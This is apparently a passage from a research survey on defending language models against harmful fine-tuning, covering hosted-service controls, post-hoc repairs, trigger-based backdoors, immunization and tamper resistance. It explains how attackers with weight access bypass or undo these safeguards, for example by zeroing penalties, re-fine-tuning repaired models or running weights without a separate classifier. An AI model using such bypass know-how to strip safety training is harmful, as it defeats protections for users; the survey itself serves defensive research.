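Newer methods constrain the direction of the updates and leave all the weights free to change. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains that AsFT keeps each update in line with a safety direction. *ASCENT* (2026) objects that such methods usually choose their protected directions before training and keep them fixed, even though the model changes during training. ASCENT recalculates the directions periodically. That could help with the problem of new routes, but it needs even closer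 control over training.

### What the provider must control

All these methods are implemented only in the training program. The provider has to add a penalty to the loss, configure the optimizer to freeze weights or alternate between datasets, and set hyperparameters such as ρ, β and the warm-up. Distance penalties also need the safe model as a reference, and mixing needs safety examples that resemble the requests the model will later face.

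An attacker with full weight access can leave out the penalty. Setting ρ to zero in the proximal update gives exactly ordinary fine-tuning, and nothing in the weights makes this harder. In the Lisa experiments, training without the defense also took about 8% less time over 1,000 steps.

### What hosted services let customers set

Published documentation shows how much of this control current providers keep. OpenAI offers supervised training, reinforcement training and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Besides the usual hyperparameters, customers who choose DPO can set beta, the weight of a penalty on distance from a reference model. Beta must be above 0 and at most 2, so customers can weaken the penalty but not switch it off. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* lists the same setting for its Azure service. OpenAI closed its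 own service in May 2026 to organizations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July to those that had not used a fine-tuned one in the previous 60 days.

Tinker gives customers much more control. According to Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* page, they can use ready-made losses for supervised and reward-based training or write their own. They can also download the trained weights. Fireworks AI lets customers control the loss and also set the learning rate and other optimizer settings at each update. Its sample code for one reward-based loss includes a KL penalty, but the customer's program calculates the penalty and the customer chooses its strength.

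| What the customer can do | Where | Assumption it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Set epochs, batch size or learning rate | OpenAI, Microsoft (batch size and learning rate), Fireworks AI (learning rate) | The provider fixes the hyperparameters |
| Set the strength of the DPO penalty | OpenAI, Microsoft | The provider decides how close the model stays to its reference |
| Train on rewards | OpenAI, Thinking Machines, Fireworks AI | Training imitates answers in the customer's file |
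| Write the loss | Thinking Machines, Fireworks AI | The provider writes the loss |
| Download the trained weights | Thinking Machines | The provider controls all later training and use |

A provider that gives customers limited control over training, such as the number of epochs, can still add a KL penalty, enforce a warm-up and cap the learning rate. It would need to test the defense across the full range of settings it permits, whereas Qi and colleagues used one learning rate per model.

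A customer-written loss is harder to accommodate. The host's servers still apply the updates, so the host could add its own penalty there. But how strong the penalty must be depends on the size of the loss it opposes, which the customer now controls. Tinker's documentation also promises customers the exact gradient of the loss they wrote, which an added penalty would change. Tinker does restrict training to LoRA, but Lermen and colleagues undid Llama 2-Chat's safety training with LoRA alone.

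Tinker trains open-weight models such as Qwen and Llama, which an attacker could download anyway, so it mainly provides the hardware to train very large ones.

Honest customers can still use these defenses on such a service. The loss that Qi and colleagues propose needs only the probability of each target token under the current model and the safe one, so a Tinker customer could write it as a custom loss. That would help a company avoid damaging its own model by accident. For some harmless datasets, a warm-up alone might be enough.

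## Post-hoc realignment: repairing the model after training

Post-hoc realignment starts from the fine-tuned weights, so the provider can use it even when the customer wrote the loss function. Most repairs need only a short calculation or a little extra training.

### Adding back a safety vector

A provider can subtract one model's weights from another's and add the difference to a third. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, use this arithmetic in a method called RESTA. They write the fine-tuned weights as

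$$\theta_{\text{tuned}}=\theta_{\text{safe}}+\delta_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

Fine-tuning changes the safety-trained model θ_safe into θ_safe + δ_task − λδ_safe, where δ_task is the change the customer wanted, δ_safe is a direction in which the weights become safer, and λ is the unknown distance the model has moved against that direction. RESTA adds γδ_safe to the fine-tuned weights. If λ is 0.8 and γ is 0.5, the model is still 0.3δ_safe short of full safety.

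Bhardwaj and colleagues estimated the safety vector by fine-tuning the safe model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers and subtracting the result from the original safe model. The more obvious method, subtracting the base model from the safety-trained one, would also capture whatever the training taught the model about being helpful.

They tested RESTA on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat after fine-tuning it on five harmless datasets: everyday instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, plus programming and mathematics. The original model gave unsafe answers to 2.2% of 550 harmful questions. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised the average to 33.6%, and RESTA cut it to 13.2%. Fine-tuning all the weights raised the average to 22.2%, and RESTA cut it to 4.7%. RESTA lowered scores on the customer's tasks by an average of 2.4% with LoRA and 0.5% with full fine-tuning.

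The 100 questions used to build the vector came from the same set of 550, which may make these results look better than they should. However, one version of RESTA lowered the average on three other sets of questions from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA training. That version also dropped 30% of the fine-tuning changes at random and scaled up the rest.

### Projecting updates onto an alignment subspace

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, also start from the difference between two models, but they use it to filter the customer's update. For each layer, they compute V = W_aligned − W_unaligned, usually from a developer's published chat and base models. The matrix

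$$\hat C=V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

projects an update ΔW onto the subspace that the columns of V span. Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with ĈΔW only if

$$\frac{\langle \Delta W,\ \hat C\,\Delta W\rangle}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert\,\lVert \hat C\,\Delta W\rVert}<\tau$$

The left side is the cosine similarity between the update and its projection. It is 1 if the update lies entirely in the subspace and close to 0 if almost none of it does.

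Suppose V is a single column, (3, 4). Then

$$\hat C=\frac{1}{25}\begin{pmatrix}9&12\\12&16\end{pmatrix}$$

An update of (4, −2) projects to (0.48, 0.64), and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.18. With a threshold τ of 0.35, Safe LoRA would keep only the projection, which is less than a fifth as long as the original update. An update of (3, 1) projects to (1.56, 2.08), with a similarity of 0.82, so the method would leave it unchanged.

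The rule doesn't distinguish between updates toward safety and updates away from it. An update of (−3, −4) would exactly reverse the safety training in this example, but it projects onto itself and so has a similarity of 1. RESTA would correct that update because it targets damage along the safety direction, while Safe LoRA targets damage perpendicular to it.

The exact formula also requires V to span only part of the space. If V is square and has full rank, Ĉ is the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. By default, Hsu and colleagues use the approximation C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which avoids this problem and takes about 9 milliseconds to compute instead of 2.2 seconds.

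In one test, projecting every layer of a Llama 2-Chat model fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples lowered its average harmfulness grade from 4.66 to 1.06 on a scale from 1 to 5. The model's general usefulness also returned almost exactly to its original level, which suggests that the projection mostly undid the fine-tuning.

A second test mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries, and Safe LoRA projected only seven layers. This lowered the harmfulness grade from 2.63 to 1.30 and the summarizing score from 50.7% to 49.8%. The summarizing score was 34% before fine-tuning, so the model kept most of its improvement.

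Safe LoRA did far worse in an outside test. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on a mixture of school mathematics and harmful examples. The harmful score was 47.2% without a repair and 46.8% with Safe LoRA. On Gemma and Qwen models, Safe LoRA slightly raised the score. Wang and colleagues were proposing a competing method and trained larger adapters for more epochs, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but Safe LoRA clearly doesn't work equally well in every setup.

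### Deleting or disturbing weights

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, try to find the weights responsible for harmful answers and set them to zero. They run a collection D of harmful questions and answers through the fine-tuned model and give each weight the score

$$h_j=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X\in D}|w_j|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert$$

where X_j is the input that weight w_j multiplies. A weight of 0.5 with an input of size 4 scores 2, while a weight of 0.9 with an input of size 1 scores 0.9. Antidote deletes the highest-scoring weights, 20% of them by default. This took about two and a half minutes in a test where fine-tuning took 47.

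The main test used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that the team had safety-trained and then fine-tuned on film reviews, with 20% harmful examples mixed in. Antidote lowered the harmful score from 79.4% to 64.6%, so the repaired model was still harmful most of the time. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.4%.

It is also unclear how precisely Antidote finds harmful weights. When Huang and colleagues calculated the weights' scores from harmless data instead of harmful data, the average harmful score after the repair rose only from 67.4% to 68.5%. With no data, Antidote deletes the largest weights, which gave a harmful score of 72.1%, compared with 69.3% with 1,000 harmful examples. Much of the benefit seems to come from deleting large weights, regardless of what those weights do.

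Wang and colleagues found something similar when they added random noise to a fine-tuned model's weights. The harmful score fell, but so did accuracy on the customer's task. Their method, Panacea, replaces the noise with a perturbation ε in the direction that most quickly raises h, the loss on harmful answers:

$$\varepsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}$$

If the gradient is (3, 4) and the size limit ρ is 0.1, the perturbation is (0.06, 0.08), and the harmful loss rises by about 0.5.

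Panacea also prepares the model for this step while it trains on the customer's data. With g as the customer's loss, the full objective is

$$\max_{w}\ \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ \lambda\big(h(w+\varepsilon)-h(w)\big)-g(w)$$

so the provider has to control the training run too. On a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on school mathematics with 10% harmful data, Panacea lowered the harmful score from 45.8% to 20.1%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 16.2% to 16.7%. Antidote reached 27.2% in the same test. Without the final perturbation, the Panacea run scored 44.3%, so nearly all the protection came from the step after training.

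### Newer repairs

Recent work helps explain why such crude changes can restore refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that 50 safety examples were enough to repair a model after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones. Even adding a fixed prefix, without changing the weights, cut the success rate of harmful requests from 59.6% to 2.1% on one version of Llama 3.1 and from 85.7% to 34.9% on another. A fixed prefix can't teach a model which requests are dangerous, so the model must have kept much of that knowledge through fine-tuning.

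Brief retraining is now a common repair, although its results vary with the method. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) lowered the share of harmful answers from 96.1% to 16.4% by retraining on selected tokens. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) found that DPO usually restored the most safety but made models less useful. Some other methods, including LoRA, left certain models less safe than before, apparently because those models' safeguards were still strong. A provider that automatically retrains every fine-tuned model could therefore make some safe models less safe.

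Other methods try to make repair less intrusive or reduce the compute it needs. *Q-realign* (2026) builds repair into quantization, the step in which providers store weights at lower precision to save memory. It repaired a 7-billion-parameter model in under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a learned safety patch and describes merging the weights of different models as the dominant approach to repair.

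*HyperSafe* (2026) adds a small classifier to the fine-tuned model instead of changing its weights. It generates the classifier from a measurement of how fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity. The classifier runs alongside the model and triggers a refusal when it classifies a request as harmful. In tests on Qwen 2 and Llama 3 models, the rate of harmful responses fell from 19–31% to below 1%, while average task accuracy stayed within 1% of the unrepaired model's.

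### Whether the cause of the damage matters

Antidote claims to work "regardless of how those harmful parameters are formed." Its experiments support this for different amounts of harmful data. As the harmful share of the film-review file rose from 5% to 50%, the score after repair rose only from 61.2% to 64.5%. But when the file contained no harmful examples, Antidote didn't improve the score, which was 52.3% without it and 52.9% with it. The experiments also took the harmful examples for the attack and the repair from the same collection, BeaverTails, though the two sets did not overlap.

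Wang and colleagues tested Panacea with attack data from a different dataset. With 5% harmful data, the harmful score fell from 74.6% to 11.7%, and with 10% it fell from 84.8% to 41.7%. The repair therefore reduced harmfulness on unfamiliar data too, but the model trained on 10% harmful data still complied with about two in five harmful requests. RESTA's published tests used only harmless fine-tuning data, so they don't establish how well it repairs a model after a deliberate attack.

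All four methods depend on a direction or a set of weights that the provider estimates in advance or from its own data. RESTA and Safe LoRA derive these from reference models, while Antidote and Panacea derive them from harmful examples. If the customer's data changes the model in some other way, there is no particular reason to expect the repair to reverse that change.

### Behavior that appears only under a trigger

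A trigger is a phrase or pattern that switches on a behavior the model otherwise does not show. Li and colleagues trained five models to comply with harmful requests when a long quotation came before the request, then tried three repairs. The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests that each model did not refuse when the trigger was present, before and after each repair.

| Model | Retraining on 50 refusals | Safe LoRA | Antidote |
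|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 84% → 86% | 100% → 100% | 94% → 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 96% → 100% | 74% → 62% | 64% → 98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 82% → 88% | 80% → 70% | 84% → 44% |
| Qwen3 4B, base | 64% → 72% | 62% → 36% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen3 4B, instruct | 56% → 6% | 8% → 0% | 4% → 6% |

Retraining nearly removed the behavior from one model and slightly increased it in the other four. Antidote also raised the 3-billion-parameter base model's compliance without the trigger from 4% to 88%. Li and colleagues counted any answer without refusal words as compliance, so part of that rise may come from a broken model producing nonsense.

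Before repair, the two instruct models refused every harmful request that came without the trigger, so a provider who tested them with ordinary harmful requests would have found nothing to fix. More refusal training can fail because the model already refuses the training examples, so they do little to change its behavior when the trigger appears.

A repair can also miss the weights that store the behavior. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used an attack that hides its trigger in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. Safe LoRA changes only the adapters, and Antidote changes only the linear layers. Safe LoRA removed the trigger completely in one of six tests, and Antidote had almost no effect in any of its six tests on Llama models. The attack made the models misclassify text rather than give harmful answers, but reaching the right weights would be just as difficult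 in either case.

SANDE, which Li and colleagues review, does target triggers. It trains a stand-in for the unknown trigger and teaches the model to ignore it. The defender must know at least part of the response that the trigger produces.

### Newly learned skills

A repair aimed at refusals may also leave a dangerous new skill in place. RESTA's safety vector comes from a model that learned to stop refusing, so it mainly captures the difference between refusing and complying. Anything else the customer's data taught, whether school mathematics or chemistry useful for making weapons, belongs to δ_task, which RESTA is designed to preserve.

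The main tests of all four methods measure answers to harmful questions and performance on ordinary tasks, and keeping what the model learned from the customer's data counts as a success. A repaired model might refuse to use a dangerous skill when asked directly but still have the skill, so anyone who found a way around the refusal could use it. Projecting every layer with Safe LoRA might remove the skill, though probably along with much of the customer's legitimate training.

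### Why the defender must act last

To make any of these repairs, the provider needs access to the fine-tuned weights, must apply the repair after the customer's last training step, and must then serve only the repaired model. The threat model in Huang and colleagues' survey meets these conditions because it assumes the provider fully controls deployment. An adaptive attacker can still design data to counter a particular repair, and Hsu and colleagues concede that this might defeat Safe LoRA. But an attacker who can only supply data can't change the weights after the repair.

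Someone who has a copy of the weights can avoid or undo the repair. If the service lets customers download the model before repairing it, they can use that version. If the service repairs the model first, they can fine-tune it again. RESTA and Safe LoRA try to bring the model back toward its original safety behavior, which Qi and colleagues showed took very few examples to break. Nothing in the design of any of the four repairs makes a second attack slower or more expensive.

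The same problem affects a provider that lets customers keep training a repaired model on its servers. The provider would have to repeat the repair after every round of training, and might lose some task accuracy each time. HyperSafe's protection is even easier to bypass, because its classifier is separate from the model and anyone with the fine-tuned weights can run them without it.

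## Immunization: making harmful training slow before anyone fine-tunes

Immunization builds protection into the weights before the attacker gets them. It aims to make harmful training take more time than the attacker has.

### Four conditions for an immunized model

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* sets out four conditions. The first is resistance. The defender chooses a limit φ on harmfulness, and f(θₜ) is the model's measured harmfulness after t steps of harmful training. Strong resistance means that no number of steps is enough:

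$$f(\theta_t)\le\varphi\quad\text{for every } t$$

Weak resistance only has to outlast the attack budget T:

$$f(\theta_t)\le\varphi\quad\text{for every } t\le T$$

Suppose harmful training pushes an ordinary model past the limit in 50 steps and an immunized one in 5,000. The immunized model is safe from an attacker who can run 1,000 steps, but not from one who can run 10,000. The paper suggests pursuing strong resistance through cryptography that would prevent anyone from modifying the weights without authorization. The methods below offer weak resistance at best.

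Whether a model counts as defended depends on φ, the limit on its harmfulness after an attack. The paper recommends setting φ to the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack. A looser limit would accept any model that ends up less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack, but the paper does not count that as an actual defense.

Stability, the second condition, requires the immunized model to do about as well as the original on harmless tasks. Generalization requires the protection to hold against harmful examples the defender didn't have. These may involve the same kind of harm the defender immunized against (in-domain) or a different kind (cross-domain), as when a defender immunizes against toxic text and the attacker trains on harmful questions and answers.

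The last condition, trainability, means that people can still fine-tune the model on harmless tasks in about as many steps as before. It is optional, because a model that nobody can train is also safe from harmful fine-tuning. But honest users of such a model would have a reason to remove the protection.

### What Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster change

The three best-known methods start from different ideas of what goes wrong during harmful fine-tuning. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, blame a shift in the model's embeddings. They ran safety examples through a model before and after fine-tuning and measured how far each layer's output had moved. It moved further when the fine-tuning file held more harmful data. Vaccine therefore trains the model to keep refusing while something disturbs its embeddings:

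$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(w,\epsilon;\,x_i,y_i)$$

Each xᵢ is a harmful request, yᵢ is its safe answer, and ε is a disturbance added to the output of every layer, with a total size of at most ρ. At each step, the program first finds the disturbance that raises the loss fastest. For layer l, whose output is eₗ, this is

$$\epsilon_l=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert}$$

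where the bottom of the fraction combines the gradients of all the layers. The program then adds the disturbance and updates the weights to lower the loss in spite of it. This roughly doubles the time that safety training takes. Vaccine needs only refusals, not harmful answers.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, try to remove what the model knows about producing harmful answers. Li and colleagues review evidence for why this might be necessary: fine-tuning often adds only a thin wrapper around an ability, and taking the wrapper off brings the ability back. The method, RepNoise, minimizes

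$$\mathcal{L}=\ell_{\text{harmless}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{harmful}}$$

The first term preserves performance on harmless text. The middle term measures how much the model's internal representations of harmful text differ from random noise, and training shrinks that difference at every layer. The last term has a minus sign, so training raises the loss on harmful answers.

RepNoise depends heavily on its noise term. Without it, an attacked model scored between 0.26 and 0.77 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.08 to 0.13 under the full method. Depth also affects whether the defense works, since it failed when Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten layers while applying it.

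Booster leaves the harmful knowledge alone and tries to make it hard to reach. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate one step of harmful fine-tuning and penalize the resulting drop in harmful loss:

$$\min_w\ f(w)+\lambda\left(h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right)$$

Here f is the loss on refusals and h is the loss on harmful answers. If the simulated step lowers the harmful loss from 2.0 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.5λ. If the loss falls only to 1.95, the penalty is 0.05λ. For a small step, the drop is about α times the length of the gradient, so Booster in effect favors weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat. Panacea, the repair method, takes a similar step in the opposite direction.

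This penalty depends on how fast the harmful loss falls, not how high it is. In the experiments, Booster's harmful loss started lower than an ordinary safety-trained model's but fell much more slowly. The next section covers TAR, which uses a related simulation, along with models built to degrade under attack.

### What the original tests measured

RepNoise is the only one of the three whose designers tested it against an attacker who holds the weights. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. The undefended model's harmfulness rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the model defended with RepNoise ended between 0.08 and 0.13, close to the strict limit for resistance. RepNoise also did well on stability, with scores on standard benchmarks falling by two points or less, and on trainability, with the model learning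 five harmless text-generation tasks about as well as the original did.

Generalization was weaker. The main tests used the same examples for the defense and the attack. When Rosati and colleagues held back whole categories of harm, the score stayed at 0.14 or below, but all those categories came from one dataset, BeaverTails. Attacks could break the defense by using a different set of harmful questions, a higher learning rate or more data. Harmless training could also weaken it. After training on one of the text-generation tasks, a later attack brought the score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without that training.

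The Vaccine and Booster papers test their defenses in a fine-tuning service, with mostly ordinary files and a fixed training recipe. Even there, Vaccine's benefit was modest. With 1,000 film reviews and harmful examples mixed in at 10%, it lowered the harmful score from 55.2% to 48.2%, and this reduction shrank as the harmful share grew. Huang and colleagues reply that ordinary screening would catch a file with a high harmful share, so Vaccine depends partly on data moderation.

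Booster did much better, but its protection also weakened as the file grew. The table gives harmful scores from the Booster experiments, in which 10% of each file was harmful.

| Examples in the file | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13.6% | 33.7% | 63.9% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| RepNoise | 13.3% | 32.1% | 58.2% | 68.6% | 73.1% |
| Vaccine | 4.5% | 28.3% | 53.6% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
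| Booster | 3.8% | 8.3% | 20.1% | 33.6% | 50.9% |

The number of epochs was fixed, so a longer file also meant more training, from about 1,000 updates for 500 examples to 5,000 for 2,500. This is weak resistance, because a customer who followed the service's rules and kept the same share of harmful examples could get past Booster half the time by uploading five times as much data.

Booster is also sensitive to how the defender sets it up. The harmful score was 5.1% when the defender simulated the attack with 50 harmful examples, but 54.0% with 20. Making the simulated step too large also ruined the defense.

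There is some reason for caution about these numbers. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, found that the BeaverTails splits used in earlier work overlapped, so some of the same material appeared in the defense, the attack and the evaluation. They built separate splits and repeated the service test on Llama 2 with 20% harmful data. On film reviews, ordinary safety training without immunization gave a harmful score of 36.3%. Booster still did better, at 14.3%, but Vaccine did worse, at 44.2%.

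### Why uneven curvature slows gradient descent

Another line of work draws on optimization theory, which relates the speed of any training run to the Hessian of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its condition number, κ = σ_max/σ_min, is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. When κ is large, the loss curves sharply in one direction and is nearly straight in another.

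A loss with two parameters shows the effect:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\,(a\,x^2+y^2)$$

The curvature is a along x and 1 along y, so κ = a when a is above 1. Gradient descent uses one learning rate for both parameters. If the rate exceeds 2/a, x overshoots further with each step and training diverges. At a rate of 1/a, x reaches its best value in one step, while y is multiplied by 1 − 1/a at each step. Y falls below 1% of its starting value after 7 steps when a = 2, but after 459 steps when a = 100.

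Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, build a definition of immunization on the standard bound for this kind of descent:

$$\lVert w_t-w^*\rVert^2\le\left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t}\lVert w_0-w^*\rVert^2$$

Here w* is the best set of weights for the attacker. The defender makes κ large for the harmful task without raising it for the model's ordinary task.

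The theory covers only a narrow attack called linear probing, in which the attacker freezes the model's features and trains a final linear layer. Even then, immunization isn't always possible. If the harmful and ordinary data vary along the same directions, in the same order of importance, no linear feature extractor can make training slow on one and fast on the other.

The experiments used house prices, handwritten digits and photographs. For house prices, the method multiplied the harmful task's condition number by 19 and cut the other task's to about 5% of its original value. It also worked on two image networks, although one, ResNet18, lost between three and six points of accuracy on its original task. When Nguyen and colleagues adapted the method to Llama 2, harmful scores were slightly higher than with ordinary safety training on all three tasks they tried.

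### Adding flat regions

In the two-parameter example, take a = 100 and start at x = 1, y = 1. One step cuts the loss from 50.5 to 0.49, a fall of 99%, even though y has barely moved. If harmful behavior depended mainly on x, a single update would restore it. The bound used by Zheng and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it is an upper bound, which only limits how slow training can be. A defender needs a limit on how fast it can be.

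Nguyen and colleagues derive a lower bound. Write G for the gap between the current harmful loss and the lowest possible one, and η for the learning rate. If κ is above 2 and η lies between 1/(κσ_max) and 2/σ_max, each step obeys

$$G_{t+1}\ \ge\ \left(1-\frac1\kappa\right)^{3}G_t-\left(\eta-\frac{1}{\kappa\,\sigma_{\max}}\right)\left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)\lVert\nabla L(\theta_t)\rVert^2$$

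At the starting point (1, 1), with η = 0.01, the gradient is (100, 1) and the right-hand side is about −50. The gap can't be negative, so the bound guarantees nothing here. At (0, 1), the gradient is (0, 1). The gap starts at 0.5, and the bound guarantees that it is still at least 0.475 after the step (the actual figure is 0.490). A large condition number therefore slows the attacker only if the gradient is also small, so the released model has to be on a plateau of the harmful loss.

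Their method, BECON, trains for both properties:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}}+\lambda_2\min_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2-\lambda_3\max_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on refusals. The plateau term is close to Booster's penalty, but gives more weight to the harmful examples whose loss would change most. The other two terms are proxies for the condition number, which takes too much compute to calculate for a large language model. The program splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups, calculates a gradient for each group, and makes the smallest gradient smaller and the largest one larger.

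These aims partly conflict, since enlarging one group's gradient works against flattening the whole batch. Combining them still worked best in the service test on school mathematics with 20% harmful data. The harmful score was 23.9% with ordinary safety training, 20.1% with the condition-number terms alone, 10.4% with the plateau term alone, and 3.7% with the full method. On film reviews, the condition-number terms alone did nearly as well as the full method (12.5% against 11.2%), so how much each part contributes depends on the task.

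BECON's harmful gradient is small because the model is on a plateau of the harmful loss where it still refuses harmful requests. Gradients also vanish at the bottom of the loss, when a model has finished learning something, but BECON had not learned the harmful behavior. Before any attack, its harmful score was 0.67%, about the same as the 0.81% for ordinary safety training.

### How the protection fades as the budget grows

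Nguyen and colleagues also gave the attacker the weights. They fine-tuned immunized Llama 2 models on harmful data alone, first for different numbers of epochs:

| Epochs | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 53.5% | 55.8% |
| Vaccine | 1.6% | 8.3% | 30.0% | 55.1% | 56.9% | 59.4% |
| Booster | 1.4% | 2.6% | 24.3% | 48.8% | 49.2% | 51.9% |
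| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 50.5% | 52.5% |

They then varied the learning rate, shown here as a multiple of the lowest rate tested:

| Learning rate | 1× | 2× | 10× | 20× | 100× | 200× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 10.2% | 13.0% | 9.6% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 56.1% |
| Vaccine | 0.9% | 1.6% | 35.6% | 54.4% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Booster | 1.0% | 1.4% | 34.5% | 49.1% | 55.7% | 56.2% |
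| BECON | 1.1% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 47.9% | 54.8% | 54.5% |

Every method resists small attacks, but by 100 epochs, or at the highest learning rate, all four models answer more than half of the harmful requests. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it". This is consistent with their bound, in which the guaranteed gap shrinks as the steps increase in number or size.

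BECON's extra components helped little in this setting. Booster had the lower score in five of the six epoch settings, and BECON in five of the six learning-rate settings, mostly by small margins. The comparison also lacks an undefended model, so it can't show how many more steps an attacker would need against any of these methods.

Luck mostly explains why RepNoise seems to resist the attack longest in the middle of both tables. The tables come from a single random seed, and when Nguyen and colleagues repeated the 20-epoch attack with two more seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4% and 36.9% instead of 15.7%, while BECON stayed between 24.6% and 27.5%.

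BECON's harmful score stayed below 6% under attacks that changed all the weights instead of using LoRA. However, these attacks used only 100 harmful examples, and the runs that varied training length lasted at most a few epochs.

Immunization made the model worse at some tasks. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.3% to 71.7%, and after ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics it solved 16.0% of problems, compared with 18.2% for the original model. It learned two other tasks at least as well as the original model did.

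### What each method assumes about the attacker

The original definition of immunization gives the defender no control over training, but most of the good results come from tests in which the defender controlled all of it. In the Vaccine and Booster experiments, the provider fixed the optimizer, the number of epochs and a learning rate 50 to 100 times lower than the one used for safety training. An attacker who has the weights doesn't have to use those settings. Independent tests of Booster, covered in a later section, change some of them.

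The table combines what each mechanism needs with the conditions under which its designers showed it working.

| Method | Attacker's data | Loss | Optimizer and learning rate | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Mostly ordinary, at most 20% harmful | Imitates the answers in the file | Fixed by the provider, with a low rate | Few enough that embeddings drift only slightly |
| RepNoise | Harm of the same kind as the defender's examples | Imitates harmful answers | Adam, within a narrow range of rates | One pass through up to 10,000 examples |
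| Booster | At most 20% harmful, similar to the defender's examples | Imitates the answers in the file | Fixed by the provider, with steps like the simulated one | Few; protection fades as the file grows |
| Condition number (Zheng and colleagues) | Varies along different directions from the ordinary data | Squared error on frozen features | Gradient descent with one rate for all parameters | Limited by the budget |
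| BECON | Similar to the defender's harmful examples | Imitates harmful answers | Gradient descent in the theory, AdamW in the tests | Limited by the budget |

The optimizer column matters because the bounds don't cover the optimizers used in the language-model tests. The bounds describe gradient descent on the full dataset with one learning rate for every parameter. The tests used Adam or its variant AdamW on small batches, and both adjust the step for each parameter separately. That adjustment can partly cancel uneven curvature, so the bounds don't establish how long these attacks should take. A later section examines proofs that an attacker can undo this kind of slowing.

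All of these tests used supervised training, and none let the attacker replace the loss. RepNoise, Booster and BECON are built around the gradient or the representations of harmful answers, but reward-based attacks like the one by Russinovich and colleagues need no sample answers. The published results for these immunization methods don't show whether they would slow such attacks at all.

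## Tamper resistance: protecting a model whose weights are public

When Nguyen and colleagues gave the attacker the weights, every immunized model they tested lost its protection within 100 epochs. Tamper resistance aims to make that protection last longer against someone who has a copy of the model and can change it in private. Researchers have tried three designs: training the model against simulated attacks, making harmful training ruin the model's general ability, and keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

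### What each threat model allows

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) present Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a defense against attackers who have unrestricted access to the weights but limited computing power. They give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit. They exclude anyone who could spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining, a limit close to the one that Rosati and colleagues set. They consider only attackers who fine-tune the model, not those who try to trick it with prompts.

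The papers on self-degrading models make different assumptions about the attacker. *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) allows the attacker any data and any loss function. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025), which presents a method called SEAM, assumes an attacker who has the weights and can choose the optimizer and learning rate, but who uses supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers. In *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker doesn't have the weights and instead uploads data to a fine-tuning service. This section includes CTRAP because it also makes the model degrade itself, even though its threat model doesn't involve public weights.

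In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues accept that anyone can modify an open-weight model in any way. They set no formal limit on the attacker and report how much fine-tuning their models withstood.

| Method | Attacker's access | Stated limits | Size of the attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Full weights | Fine-tuning only, with bounded compute such as 500 steps | 500 steps in the main tests, 1,000 in a few others |
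| SDD | Full weights | None on data or loss | 10 to 100 harmful examples in the main test |
| SEAM | Full weights | Supervised fine-tuning | 250 steps in the main test, up to 50,000 at low learning rates |
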